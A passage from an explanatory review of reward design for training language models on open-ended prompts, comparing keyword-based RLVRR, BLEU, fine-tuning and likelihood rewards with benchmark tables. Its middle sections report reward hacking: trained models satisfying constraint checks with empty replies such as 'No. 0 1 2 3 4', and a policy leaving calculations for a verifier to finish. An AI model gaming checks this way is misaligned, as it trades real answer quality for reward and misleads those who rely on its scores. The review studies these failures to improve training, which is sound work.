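| Longer answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| Dangerous answer | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

With the same two references, BLEU gave the paraphrase 0.48 and the dangerous answer 0.80. The content reward correctly ranks the paraphrase higher, because the dangerous answer lacks the keyword "not cancer". But if GPT-4o-mini had chosen "cancer" and "treatment" as the keywords for the last two points, the dangerous answer would have received a perfect content reward.

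The dangerous answer has the right length and layout, so its style score lifts its final reward above that of the longer answer, which is accurate. In a GRPO group of just these three answers, the advantages would be +1.37 for the paraphrase, −0.37 for the dangerous answer and −0.99 for the longer one, so the update would push hardest against an accurate answer. Raising the upper length limit to 30 words would increase the longer answer's reward to 0.86 and rank it above the dangerous one. GPT-4o-mini makes choices like this limit for every prompt, and the method depends on those choices being good on average.

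### Results and cost

Jiang and colleagues trained with GRPO on 10,000 prompts, using eight rollouts for each, and compared RLVRR with other rewards on the same prompts. The reward model had 8 billion parameters and led the RewardBench ranking of reward models in September 2025. The rubric judge was GPT-4o-mini grading against a checklist. RLPR is one of the likelihood methods. The table shows the average over AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, IFEval and FollowBench. The Qwen columns start from base models, and the Llama column from Meta's finished assistant.

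| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 26.7 | 36.3 | 43.1 |
| SFT, 100,000 examples | 30.5 | 38.5 | 44.8 |
| GRPO, random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| GRPO, RLPR | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO, rubric judge | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| GRPO, reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| GRPO, RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

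RLVRR scores highest in every column, 2.0 to 2.5 points above the reward model. It also improves models already trained extensively as assistants. With Alibaba's own assistant versions of Qwen, it raised the 3B model from 29.3 to 36.4 and the 7B model from 41.0 to 46.4, compared with 33.7 and 44.5 for the reward model.

In the Llama column, BLEU lowered the assistant's average score, even though SFT on 10,000 of these references improved it. The loss came mainly from IFEval, where the score fell from 76.8 to 69.2, and from FollowBench, while the Arena-Hard score rose. This complicates the earlier explanation for BLEU's mixed results, that word overlap hurts once the policy writes better than its references. The assistant could still learn from these references through SFT, so training with a reference-based reward can evidently miss what makes good references useful.

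On the Qwen base models, most of RLVRR's lead over the reward model also comes from IFEval and FollowBench, which test whether a response obeys specific constraints. They account for about three quarters of the lead on the 3B model and four fifths on the 7B. On AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where a judge picks the better response, the lead is 0.8 to 1.6 points. On Llama, by contrast, the lead is largest on AlpacaEval 2 (36.7 against 32.5).

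The choice of judge may also partly explain these small leads on judged benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, and GPT-4.1-mini, from the same company, graded the results. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor models trained on a related model's text, with an average bias of 8.9% when the judge and the text's author belonged to the same series and 2.8% when they belonged only to the same family. Any such bias would help RLVRR, SFT and BLEU more than the reward model, because all three learn from GPT-4o-mini's writing. It can't explain RLVRR's lead of more than four points on IFEval with both Qwen base models, because a program scores that benchmark.

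Preparing the data cost an estimated $21.36 in API fees: $8.33 for extra references, $1.71 for key points, $7.06 for keywords and $4.26 for style checks. During training, an average step with RLVRR took 122.42 seconds, 0.71% longer than with a random reward and about the same as with BLEU. Steps with the reward model took 8.28% longer than with a random reward. RLVRR saves about 7% of training time compared with the reward model, and it also saves the memory that model occupies. The time saving is modest because every method spends most of each step on the same work, such as generating rollouts and updating the policy.

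### Why not just fine-tune on the references?

SFT is a much simpler method that uses the same references, and it does well in the table above. With 100,000 examples, it trails RLVRR overall by 0.6 points on the 3B model, 1.3 on the 7B model and 1.5 on Llama. On AlpacaEval 2, the 3B model scores higher with SFT than with RLVRR, 25.1 to 23.7.

The paper's abstract emphasizes that RLVRR beats SFT with a tenth of the data. The smaller dataset matters a great deal if physicians or lawyers have to write the references, but little when GPT-4o-mini writes them, because another 90,000 references would cost about $37 at the team's prices. RLVRR also requires the model to generate 80,000 responses (eight rollouts for each of 10,000 prompts), while SFT requires none.

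The comparison with SFT on 10,000 examples has a different weakness, which is that RLVRR gets more information from the teacher model on each prompt. It gets three references instead of one, a list of what matters in the question, and weights for the style features. The extra references explain little of the gap, since RLVRR with a single reference still averaged 30.7, four points above SFT. The key points and keywords may explain more, because they identify which 15% of the text training should focus on, and SFT cannot use that information.

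Jiang and colleagues explain the gap by memorization. They took 1,000 prompts from the training set and 1,000 unseen ones, generated responses with an SFT model and an RLVRR model, and compared these with the references. On training prompts, the SFT model had the higher BLEU. On unseen prompts its advantage disappeared and slightly reversed. Similarity of meaning, measured with sentence embeddings, showed the same pattern:

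| Model | Training prompts | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| RLVRR | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The SFT model does seem to have memorized more, but RLVRR's similarity also falls, by 0.06 compared with 0.09 for SFT. SFT also trained on its examples three times and RLVRR only once, which would encourage memorization with any training method. Similarity to a reference is also only a rough guide to quality on open-ended prompts, for the same reasons that make it an imperfect reward.

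The team's account fits a popular but unevenly supported view that SFT memorizes while reinforcement learning generalizes. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), the experiments behind this view differ widely, and some used only brief SFT or SFT data without long worked reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that ordinary SFT can match or beat reinforcement learning when it has suitable data.

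Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the effect of the amount of data most directly, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse. But reinforcement learning had used eight rollouts per problem. With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, SFT nearly closed the gap. When they matched reinforcement learning's total number of rollouts, about 138,000 including wrong ones, SFT generalized equally well. Training on a mixture of 90% solutions from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better still.

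These results concern maths, where reasoning methods may carry over between tasks in a way that advice or letters do not. The best data also came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT did not replace reinforcement learning. Even so, the results suggest that SFT on 100,000 examples is the fairer comparison for RLVRR's 80,000 rollouts, and RLVRR's lead is smallest in that comparison.

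One of Jiang and colleagues' own experiments also suggests that part of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may come from the text the trained model produces. They had the RLVRR-trained 3B model answer the 10,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on its answers. The copy averaged 29.2, against 26.7 for SFT on GPT-4o-mini's references. Hou and colleagues likewise found that training on text from a model close to the one being trained can work better than training on text from a stronger model.

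RLVRR has a clearer advantage over SFT on skills that training isn't meant to change. SFT on 100,000 examples lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.8 to 60.4 on the 3B model and from 74.2 to 70.9 on the 7B. RLVRR raised them slightly, to 67.9 and 75.7. Averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, RLVRR beat the 100,000-example SFT by 3.4 points on the 3B model, 2.5 on the 7B and 2.8 on Llama. This is a good reason to choose RLVRR over fine-tuning on plenty of references if the model needs to keep its other abilities, but there is little reason to prefer it for open-ended scores alone.

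### Why BLEU looks so much worse here

Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward, and it scored only 1.3 points below the same model trained with a reward model. Jiang and colleagues used the same base model and training algorithm, but their BLEU-trained model scored 5.7 points below the one trained with a reward model and 4.7 below SFT on the same prompts.

The two papers average over different benchmarks, but this can't be the main explanation. Both include Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1-mini as judge and GPT-4-0314 as the opponent. Alibaba's 7B assistant scored almost the same in both papers, so the Arena-Hard scores are roughly comparable.

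| | Chang and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 5,000 hardest of 50,000 | 10,000 at random |
| References | People and various models, up to 512 tokens | GPT-4o-mini, about 650 tokens on average |
| Limit on rollouts | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Arena-Hard: Alibaba's assistant | 37.9 | 37.1 |
| Arena-Hard: SFT, several passes | 31.4 | 53.2 |
| Arena-Hard: BLEU | 29.3 | 44.1 |
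| Arena-Hard: reward model | 29.8 | 53.5 |

With the new set-up in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, BLEU's score on Arena-Hard rose by nearly 15 points, while SFT and the reward model improved by more than 20. BLEU's smaller gain still needs explaining.

Prompt selection is one likely reason for the discrepancy between the papers. In Chang and colleagues' tests, training on the hardest prompts beat training on random ones by 4.6 points, about the size of the discrepancy. Prompt selection would explain it only if reward models gain less from hard prompts, which Chang and colleagues suspected but did not test directly. They trained a reward model on prompts that were hard by BLEU and on prompts that were hard by its own scores, with nearly identical results, but they did not train one on random prompts.

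Long references probably hurt BLEU too. When Chang and colleagues replaced their references with ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 670 tokens, the trained model scored 34.6, hardly better than the untrained model's 34.3. References of 300 to 400 tokens from three other commercial models gave scores between 41.2 and 42.9. The 512-token limit on rollouts caused part of the problem, because against a 670-token reference even a rollout of the maximum length has a brevity penalty of about e^(1 − 670/512) ≈ 0.73. Jiang and colleagues' higher limit removes that obstacle but not another that Chang and colleagues propose, which is that long texts contain so many unmatched phrases that they obscure the differences between rollouts. RLVRR's content reward should suffer less from this because it ignores about 85% of the reference.

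The baselines were also stronger. Jiang and colleagues used a newer reward model from the same developer, and the SFT scores suggest that GPT-4o-mini's references were much better training material for Arena-Hard's technical questions.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) independently evaluates the models that Chang and colleagues released. On four chat and writing benchmarks, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B averaged 19.7, against 30.2 for a version trained with a reward model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 11.6 and 24.0. The comparison was not controlled, because the reward-model versions were trained on different prompts and planned their answers before writing them. The BLEU-trained Qwen model did score higher on the second version of Arena-Hard, 12.8 to 10.8.

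The two papers are probably compatible. BLEU can come close to a reward model on prompts that the base model fails and that have fairly short references. It falls behind on ordinary prompts with long references, which is the setting where RLVRR leads it by about 7 to 8 points. Training with each reward separately on Chang and colleagues' hardest prompts would show how much of that lead remains.

### When a program checks the wrong thing exactly

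Jiang and colleagues describe their reward as verifiable, and it is in the sense that running the same checks on the same response gives the same score. But a program can count words without error and still reward a bad answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) separate errors in applying a criterion from errors in the criterion itself, and note that a better judge fixes only the first kind. RLVRR makes almost no errors in applying its criteria, so nearly all its risk comes from the choice of keywords and style features.

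Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, show how large this risk can be. They studied prompts made of a request and some constraints, such as a rule about how many numbers to include. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y given request x and constraints c is

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x)$$

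A program that checks the constraints covers only the first factor, not the second, which is whether y is a plausible answer to the request. Across five set-ups with models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, training on the program's score raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98% to 44.93%, but answer quality, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. Much larger models also showed the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave an answer rated 9.33 to one request, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check.

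That study used IFBench as its test, which *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) introduced after finding that most models overfit to a small set of checkable constraints. RLVRR's clearest advantage over the reward model is on IFEval, an older benchmark of the same kind, so part of that advantage might not reflect better answers.

RLVRR is nevertheless less exposed than training on constraints alone. Its style checks resemble the constraints that Yoon and colleagues studied, but its content reward replaces the missing factor. A reply like DeepSeek's would match hardly any keywords, so even with perfect style it could score only slightly above 0.5. RLVRR also scored well above the untrained model on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which would be hard to explain if its answers had become empty.

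Keywords are still only a proxy for content. In the Facebook example, the model trained with a reward model gave a wrong answer that includes "Meta", "October 2021" and "rebranding". A keyword list for the correct answer could easily contain all three, and a text search would match them even though the answer denies the fact they are supposed to indicate. RLVRR's own model answered this question correctly, so the weakness did not show up there.

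Language models also make mistakes when they write checks. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that 61.9% of the tests a language model wrote for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution. Style checks are simpler than software tests, and running them on the reference is the right way to find bad ones. But the filter is weak as Jiang and colleagues describe it. A reference compared with itself gets a content score of 1 for every key point whose keywords it contains. Since the filter drops a prompt only when the content and style scores are both below 0.7, a reference could fail most of its own style checks and stay in the training set. Dropping prompts where either score is low would be an easy improvement.

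How much these flaws matter depends on whether the policy can learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that exploitable errors do far more harm than random ones, which mostly slow learning down. RLVRR's keywords differ from prompt to prompt and the policy never sees them, so it can't learn a single word that always earns reward. But it can hit more keywords on any prompt by writing more, and it learned to do so when the team rewarded just the share of keywords present. With the full formula, responses grew longer early in training, then shortened and levelled off.

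## Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference more probable

RLVRR's reward depends on keywords and style checks that another language model chose. Proponents of likelihood rewards think training needs no outside checker, because the policy's own probabilities can indicate whether its reasoning leads to a good answer. The policy reasons about the prompt, the trainer appends the reference to that reasoning, and the reward rises with the probability that the policy assigns to the reference.

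In the kidney example, suppose one rollout concludes that the cyst is harmless and another that it is malignant. The reference continues "It is not cancer." After "It is", the policy might give "not" a probability of 0.9 following the first rollout's reasoning and 0.05 following the second's. BLEU hardly penalized a missing "not", but a likelihood reward can fall sharply when the reasoning makes that one word improbable.

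The reward also takes little compute, because the policy processes the reference in a single pass without generating anything. In *NOVER* (2025), this took about 5% of training time. Verifier models need more compute and can make odd mistakes. When *NOVER* used one as the reward, the policy learned to sketch only the first steps of a calculation, and the verifier finished the rest and gave the policy credit for it.

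### Exact matching without sampling an answer

The simplest likelihood reward is the probability of the whole reference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, call their version VeriFree. Write x for the prompt, c for the reasoning and z for the reference, which has T tokens. If $p_t$ is the probability of the reference's token t, given the prompt, the reasoning and the reference's earlier tokens, the reward is

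$$r_{\text{VeriFree}} = \pi(z \mid x, c) = p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T$$

On average, this equals the reward from exact matching. Suppose the policy has reasoned about the sum of the numbers from 1 to 40 and now has a 30% chance of writing 820. An ordinary RLVR trainer samples an answer, so this reasoning gets a reward of 1 three times in ten and 0 otherwise. VeriFree gives it 0.3 every time. In general, for answers y sampled after the reasoning,

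$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = z\}\big] = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x, c)\,\mathbf{1}\{y = z\} = \pi(z \mid x, c)$$

because only one term in the sum is not zero. Zhou and colleagues proved that removing the luck of the final draw never increases the variance of the estimated update and usually reduces it.

The equality holds only if there is a single correct string. A maths checker accepts both "8/5" and "1.6", while VeriFree rewards only the form in the dataset. This does little harm in maths, where scores improved only slightly when Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers to the training data. The equality is a problem for open-ended prompts, because exact matching gives nearly every good response a reward of 0.

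### What happens with a 300-token reference

Long references also cause a numerical problem. Suppose a reference has 300 tokens, the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and better reasoning raises each to 0.51.

| Reward | Every token at 0.50 | Every token at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸ |
| Log-probability | −207.9 | −202.0 |
| Mean token probability | 0.50 | 0.51 |

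The better reasoning makes the reference about 380 times as probable, but VeriFree's reward rises by only 2 × 10⁻⁸⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds numbers that small to zero, so the policy learns nothing. Zhou and colleagues trained only on references of fewer than seven tokens. Six tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a joint probability of about 0.016, which is small but usable.

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, $\log p_1 + \dots + \log p_T$, and the difference between the two lines of reasoning becomes a manageable 5.9. Some versions divide the sum by $T$ so that prompts with long references don't dominate training.

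Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the token probabilities instead:

$$r_{\text{RLPR}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Rewarding the mean probability of the reference's tokens, rather than the product, keeps the reward from swinging wildly when the reference uses an unexpected synonym. For example, if three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the mean only goes from 0.54 to 0.55. But the mean is also insensitive to words that matter. If bad reasoning cuts the probability of "not" from 0.9 to 0.01 in a 300-token reference, the reference's total log-probability falls by 4.5, but the mean falls by only 0.003, which small changes in the other 299 tokens can easily hide.

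RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets with no reasoning, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. This baseline is the same for every rollout on a prompt, and GRPO already subtracts the group mean, so subtracting the baseline affects training only because of the clipping. Reasoning that makes the reference less probable gets 0, no matter how much it lowers the probability. Yu and colleagues also drop prompts whose rewards vary little within the group, using a threshold that changes during training.

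### Rewards that depend on the group

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, start from a different goal, which is to maximize the log of the reference's probability averaged over all the reasoning that the policy might produce. The average of the logs is always lower than the log of the average, or equal to it (Jensen's inequality), so the plain log-probability reward underestimates that goal. Their method, JEPO, scores the G rollouts for a prompt together:

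$$r_{\text{JEPO}} = \log\left(\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \pi(z \mid x, c_i)\right)$$

In JEPO, each rollout's advantage is the group reward minus the same reward computed without that rollout. Suppose the reasoning in four rollouts gives the reference probabilities of 0.4, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The average of the logs is −3.68, while JEPO's group reward, the log of the average probability, is −2.23. JEPO's advantages are +2.37 for the success and −0.26 for each failure. With plain log-probability, and the average of the other three as the baseline, they are +3.69 and −1.23. Relative to the advantage for the success, the penalty for each failure is about a third as large under JEPO as under plain log-probability, so the policy can try unusual reasoning at less risk as long as another rollout in the group succeeds.

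NOVER ranks the rollouts instead. It uses perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the policy is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. NOVER adjusts this for the length of the reasoning, |c|:

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{\sum_{t} \log p_t}{T \cdot N}\right), \qquad N = \max(1,\; 1 + \log |c|)$$

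In a group of eight, the rollout with the lowest P gets a reward of 1, the next gets 0.875, and so on down to 0.125. If the task has one right answer, only the best rollout gets a reward. Ranking prevents a few extreme perplexities from destabilizing training, but it discards information about how much better one rollout is than another.

The adjustment also favors long reasoning. If every reference token has a probability of 0.5, P falls from 1.23 after 10 tokens of reasoning to 1.13 after 100, although the extra 90 tokens didn't make the reference more probable. NOVER counters this with an efficiency reward, which is the share of other rollouts that are both longer and higher in perplexity than the one being scored.

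### The two parts of the log-probability update

A rule-based checker stays the same as the policy changes, but a log-probability reward depends on the policy. This adds a second part to the update. The expected reward for a prompt is

$$J = \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\, \log \pi(z \mid x, c)$$

and both factors depend on the policy's parameters. The product rule gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_c \log \pi(z \mid x, c)\, \nabla \pi(c \mid x) \;+\; \sum_c \pi(c \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(z \mid x, c)$$

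Since $\nabla \pi(c \mid x) = \pi(c \mid x)\, \nabla \log \pi(c \mid x)$, this equals an average over sampled reasoning:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\underbrace{\log \pi(z \mid x, c)\, \nabla \log \pi(c \mid x)}_{\text{reinforcement on the reasoning}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x, c)}_{\text{SFT on the reference}}\Big]$$

The reinforcement term makes reasoning more probable if it led to a high reward. Trainers subtract the other rollouts' average reward from each rollout's reward, which reduces noise without changing the expected update. The SFT term trains the policy to write the reference after the reasoning it has just produced. If the reasoning is empty, the reinforcement term contributes nothing and the update is ordinary SFT.

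Zhou and colleagues object to the SFT term because it has the same weight after good and bad reasoning. If the policy reasons its way to seven apples when the answer is six, the update still trains it to write "6", which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree's gradient, derived the same way, multiplies the SFT term by the reference's probability after the reasoning, π(z | x, c), so a reference that is improbable after bad reasoning has little influence. But with long references, both this weight and the reward approach zero.

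RLPR and NOVER have no SFT term. They reinforce the whole sampled response, including the final answer, even though their likelihood rewards depend only on the reasoning and the reference. An excellent answer and a poor one that follow the same reasoning get the same likelihood reward. This matters little when the reasoning already contains the numerical answer, but it matters more for a task like writing a letter, which a model can plan well and still write badly.

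### Short answers

On questions with short answers, likelihood rewards work about as well as rewards from a checker. Zhou and colleagues used a likelihood reward to train a base model, Qwen3-8B, on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. Its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when trained with a verifier model. In Yu and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, RLPR averaged 53.6 across seven reasoning benchmarks, against 52.6 for a rule-based checker, 52.0 for a verifier model and 49.4 for VeriFree. These benchmarks don't include open-ended tasks such as writing letters or giving advice. On Jiang and colleagues' open-ended prompts, RLPR scored less than a point above SFT on the same examples.

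The most systematic comparison comes from Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They took two 3-billion-parameter models already trained as assistants, one Llama and one Qwen, and trained them further on two sets of short-answer maths problems, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved after training with 32 rollouts per problem, when it always picked its most probable next token.

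| Training | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| SFT on final answers | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
| Exact-match reward | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Mean token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |

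Every likelihood reward matches or slightly beats exact matching, except log-probability in the last column, which trails by less than half a point. Each cell has only two training runs, so the ranking among these rewards means little. SFT does badly because it trains the model to answer without reasoning first.

Training with log-probability can lower accuracy when answers are sampled at random according to the model's probabilities. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that a Llama model trained this way solved 34.7% of MATH under this sampling, compared with 41.4% after training with probability or exact matching. The log-probability model spreads some probability over every plausible answer because its reward severely penalizes confident mistakes. This also gives it a much lower perplexity on the correct answers, 2.2 compared with 7.1 for probability and 13.9 for exact matching.

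### Long answers and the disappearing reasoning

The same team then trained both models on two datasets of about 50,000 examples each, both with long references. One dataset contains mathematical proofs, and the other, Alpaca, contains everyday instructions with model-written answers. No program can check these responses, so the team measured perplexity on references that the models had not seen. The number in parentheses in the table is the average length of the reasoning in tokens, including formatting, which accounts for the 5 tokens in the SFT row.

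| Training | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 (474) | 3.27 (226) | 3.85 (134) | 4.04 (84) |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 3.62 (470) | 3.27 (225) | 4.84 (59) | 3.66 (17) |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 (9) | 2.78 (10) | 2.59 (9) | 2.46 (15) |
| Log-probability | 3.04 (9) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (14) | 2.44 (17) |
| JEPO | 3.04 (34) | 2.78 (14) | 2.57 (15) | 2.45 (17) |
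| SFT, no reasoning | 3.04 (5) | 2.77 (5) | 2.56 (5) | 2.44 (5) |

As the arithmetic predicts, the models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward, and the Llama model got worse on Alpaca. The log-probability reward matches SFT, but it does so by almost eliminating the reasoning, so it amounts to SFT with extra computation. On proofs, the Llama model's reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9, about four of which were not formatting.

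Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried three fixes:

- A stronger KL penalty preserved the reasoning but made the references less probable.
- A penalty for each token short of a minimum length, between 100 and 500, had the same effect.
- For a warm start, they first fine-tuned the model to write references after reasoning of its own, without training the reasoning. Reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but perplexity still only matched SFT.

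They can explain how the decline in reasoning length starts. They sampled 1,000 reasoning chains for each of 100 problems from the Llama model before training, and found that for a given problem, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference. The model also assigned the reference a higher probability directly after the question than after its own reasoning. Since the update compares rollouts for the same problem, it pushes the policy towards shorter reasoning. On maths problems with short answers, reasoning length also fell at first, then recovered.

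Why it never recovers with long answers is less clear. With only a single reward, learning which parts of long reasoning are useful takes more training, so the reasoning may shrink before good reasoning can emerge. If so, the length penalty should have helped, but it didn't. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest that a long answer gives the network room to work things out internally as it writes, so written reasoning adds little, but they have not tested this.

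The way these methods score references may partly explain this. As in SFT, the policy predicts each token with the reference's earlier tokens in context. After "It is not cancer, and it does", the next "not" is nearly certain with or without reasoning. In a 300-token reference, reasoning might substantially change the odds of only a few tokens, but the reward sums over all 300. If so, giving those few tokens more weight should help the policy keep reasoning. RLVRR similarly scores only the reference's keywords, though it checks for them in the rollout's own answer.

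### The case from longer training

Tang and colleagues got a better result with JEPO on proofs. They trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a dataset of about 58,000 proofs. At both sizes, JEPO made unseen proofs more probable than SFT did after the same number of passes over the data, and it levelled off at a better value. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that these runs lasted about ten times as long as their own. Tang and colleagues also used 64 or 128 prompts per update instead of 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower. Slower, steadier training may give useful reasoning time to develop before the policy stops reasoning. The larger models may also have reasoned better from the start.

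Comparing JEPO and SFT after equal passes over the data favors JEPO, which uses much more computation because it generates four rollouts for every proof while SFT generates none. JEPO's results on proofs also depend heavily on its SFT term. When Tang and colleagues removed the term, the 70B model levelled off at a worse value, and cutting its weight to 0.01 slowed learning considerably. On short maths answers, however, weights of 0.01 or less worked best, because a larger SFT term encouraged the model to memorize answers.

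Both teams measured the probability their models assigned to reference proofs, but neither checked whether the proofs the models wrote were correct. Their results on maths problems with checkable answers show that the two measures can diverge. In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' MATH experiments with Llama, models trained with exact-match and log-probability rewards solved about the same share of problems, yet one model's perplexity was six times the other's. In Tang and colleagues' experiments on a harder set of maths problems, a model trained by reinforcement learning with a checker solved more and more test problems, but the reference answers became no more probable. A model can improve by getting better at answers that differ from the reference. On open-ended prompts, where many more answers are acceptable, perplexity should be an even weaker guide to quality.

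The harder maths set offers better evidence for JEPO because Tang and colleagues graded the model's own answers. A program cannot verify the answers to at least 40% of the set's roughly 22,000 problems. On those problems, the program and an LLM judge together rated JEPO's answers somewhat higher than those from ordinary RLVR, which can learn only from problems the program can check. These answers are still mathematical expressions, which are much shorter and more constrained than an essay.

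### Planning the next chapter of a novel

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, tested a likelihood reward on fiction and had people judge the results. They used 30 books published in or after 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them, with 22 for training and four for testing. The policy reads a sketch of the whole story, a summary of events so far, notes on three main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about these and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model then writes the chapter from the plan.

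The reward is the percentage by which the plan lowers the frozen copy's perplexity on the chapter that the novelist actually wrote:

$$I = \left(1 - \frac{\text{perplexity with the plan}}{\text{perplexity without it}}\right) \times 100$$

A plan that improves the real chapter's perplexity by less than 0.05% earns a reward of 0. An improvement of 0.05% to 1% earns 0.5, one of 1% to 2% earns 0.9, and anything higher earns 1. For example, a plan that lowers perplexity from 12.0 to 11.8 improves it by 1.7% and earns 0.9. Before training, the 7B model's plans made the real chapter 0.06% less probable on average, so useful plans were rare and training had to reward even small gains.

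In pairwise comparisons, people preferred the resulting chapters to those from untrained models and SFT models on almost every criterion, most clearly in science fiction and fantasy. This is the strongest evidence that likelihood rewards can improve open-ended writing, because the judges compared the chapters themselves, not their resemblance to the original. The test covers chapters from only four books. The policy also receives a synopsis of roughly what should happen, so the results provide little evidence about its ability to invent a plot.

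The design also keeps reasoning from disappearing the way it did in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' experiments. Since the chapter writer never changes, there is no SFT term, and the policy can't raise its reward by learning to write the chapter directly. An empty plan would improve nothing and earn a reward of 0. Freezing the writer limits the prose to the original model's ability, but it leaves the plan as the only thing training can improve.

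Short reasoning can still be useful. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) let the policy replace some of its written reasoning with vectors that it feeds back to itself. On chapter planning and on spotting plot holes, this kept 69% to 96% of the gain from ordinary reinforcement learning, with final reasoning 77% to 92% shorter. On the proofs, by contrast, models with almost no reasoning did just as well.

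### Putting the response where the reasoning goes

NOVER also avoids the SFT term, and it computes its probabilities with a slowly updated copy of the policy. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote short therapeutic stories for autistic children, a judge accepted 50.8% of them after NOVER training, 37.9% after SFT and 24.2% without further training. Alibaba's own assistant version of the model reached 67.7%. Early versions of NOVER were unstable. In some runs the reasoning grew into long, garbled text, and in others it shrank to little more than a keyword naming the subject of the question. The slow copy, the efficiency reward and a rule that gives badly formatted responses no reward kept the full method stable for more than 200,000 steps.

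SFT still outperformed NOVER when the policy had to learn a kind of response it rarely produces. Some questions in FANToM, a test about what characters in a conversation know, have false premises, such as asking for someone's opinion of a film discussed while they were out of the room. The 7B model scored 29.7% after SFT and 23.4% after NOVER. SFT can teach the model to refuse such questions by copying the reference, but NOVER can reinforce a refusal only if the policy samples one.

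Likelihood rewards ignore the answer the policy writes, and the most interesting experiment in *NOVER* addresses this. The policy writes a story and then an assessment of it. The reference is a set of written criteria for a good story rather than an example story, and the reward depends on how probable the policy's story makes these criteria. The story takes the place of the reasoning, so the reward applies to the text that a reader will see. Acceptance rose from 50.8% to 64.4% without any example stories, and human annotators who compared 100 pairs preferred the new stories on all six criteria.

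## Judging against a reference or a rubric made from it

NOVER's last experiment rewarded the policy for stories that made a list of written criteria more probable. A more direct approach is to ask a language model whether a response meets the criteria or agrees with a reference. The argument for this is that a language model can recognize paraphrases that a text search misses, and that it judges more reliably when it has a reference. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that judging an answer without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in it, while a judge with a reference only has to check whether the two disagree.

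### Deciding whether two answers agree

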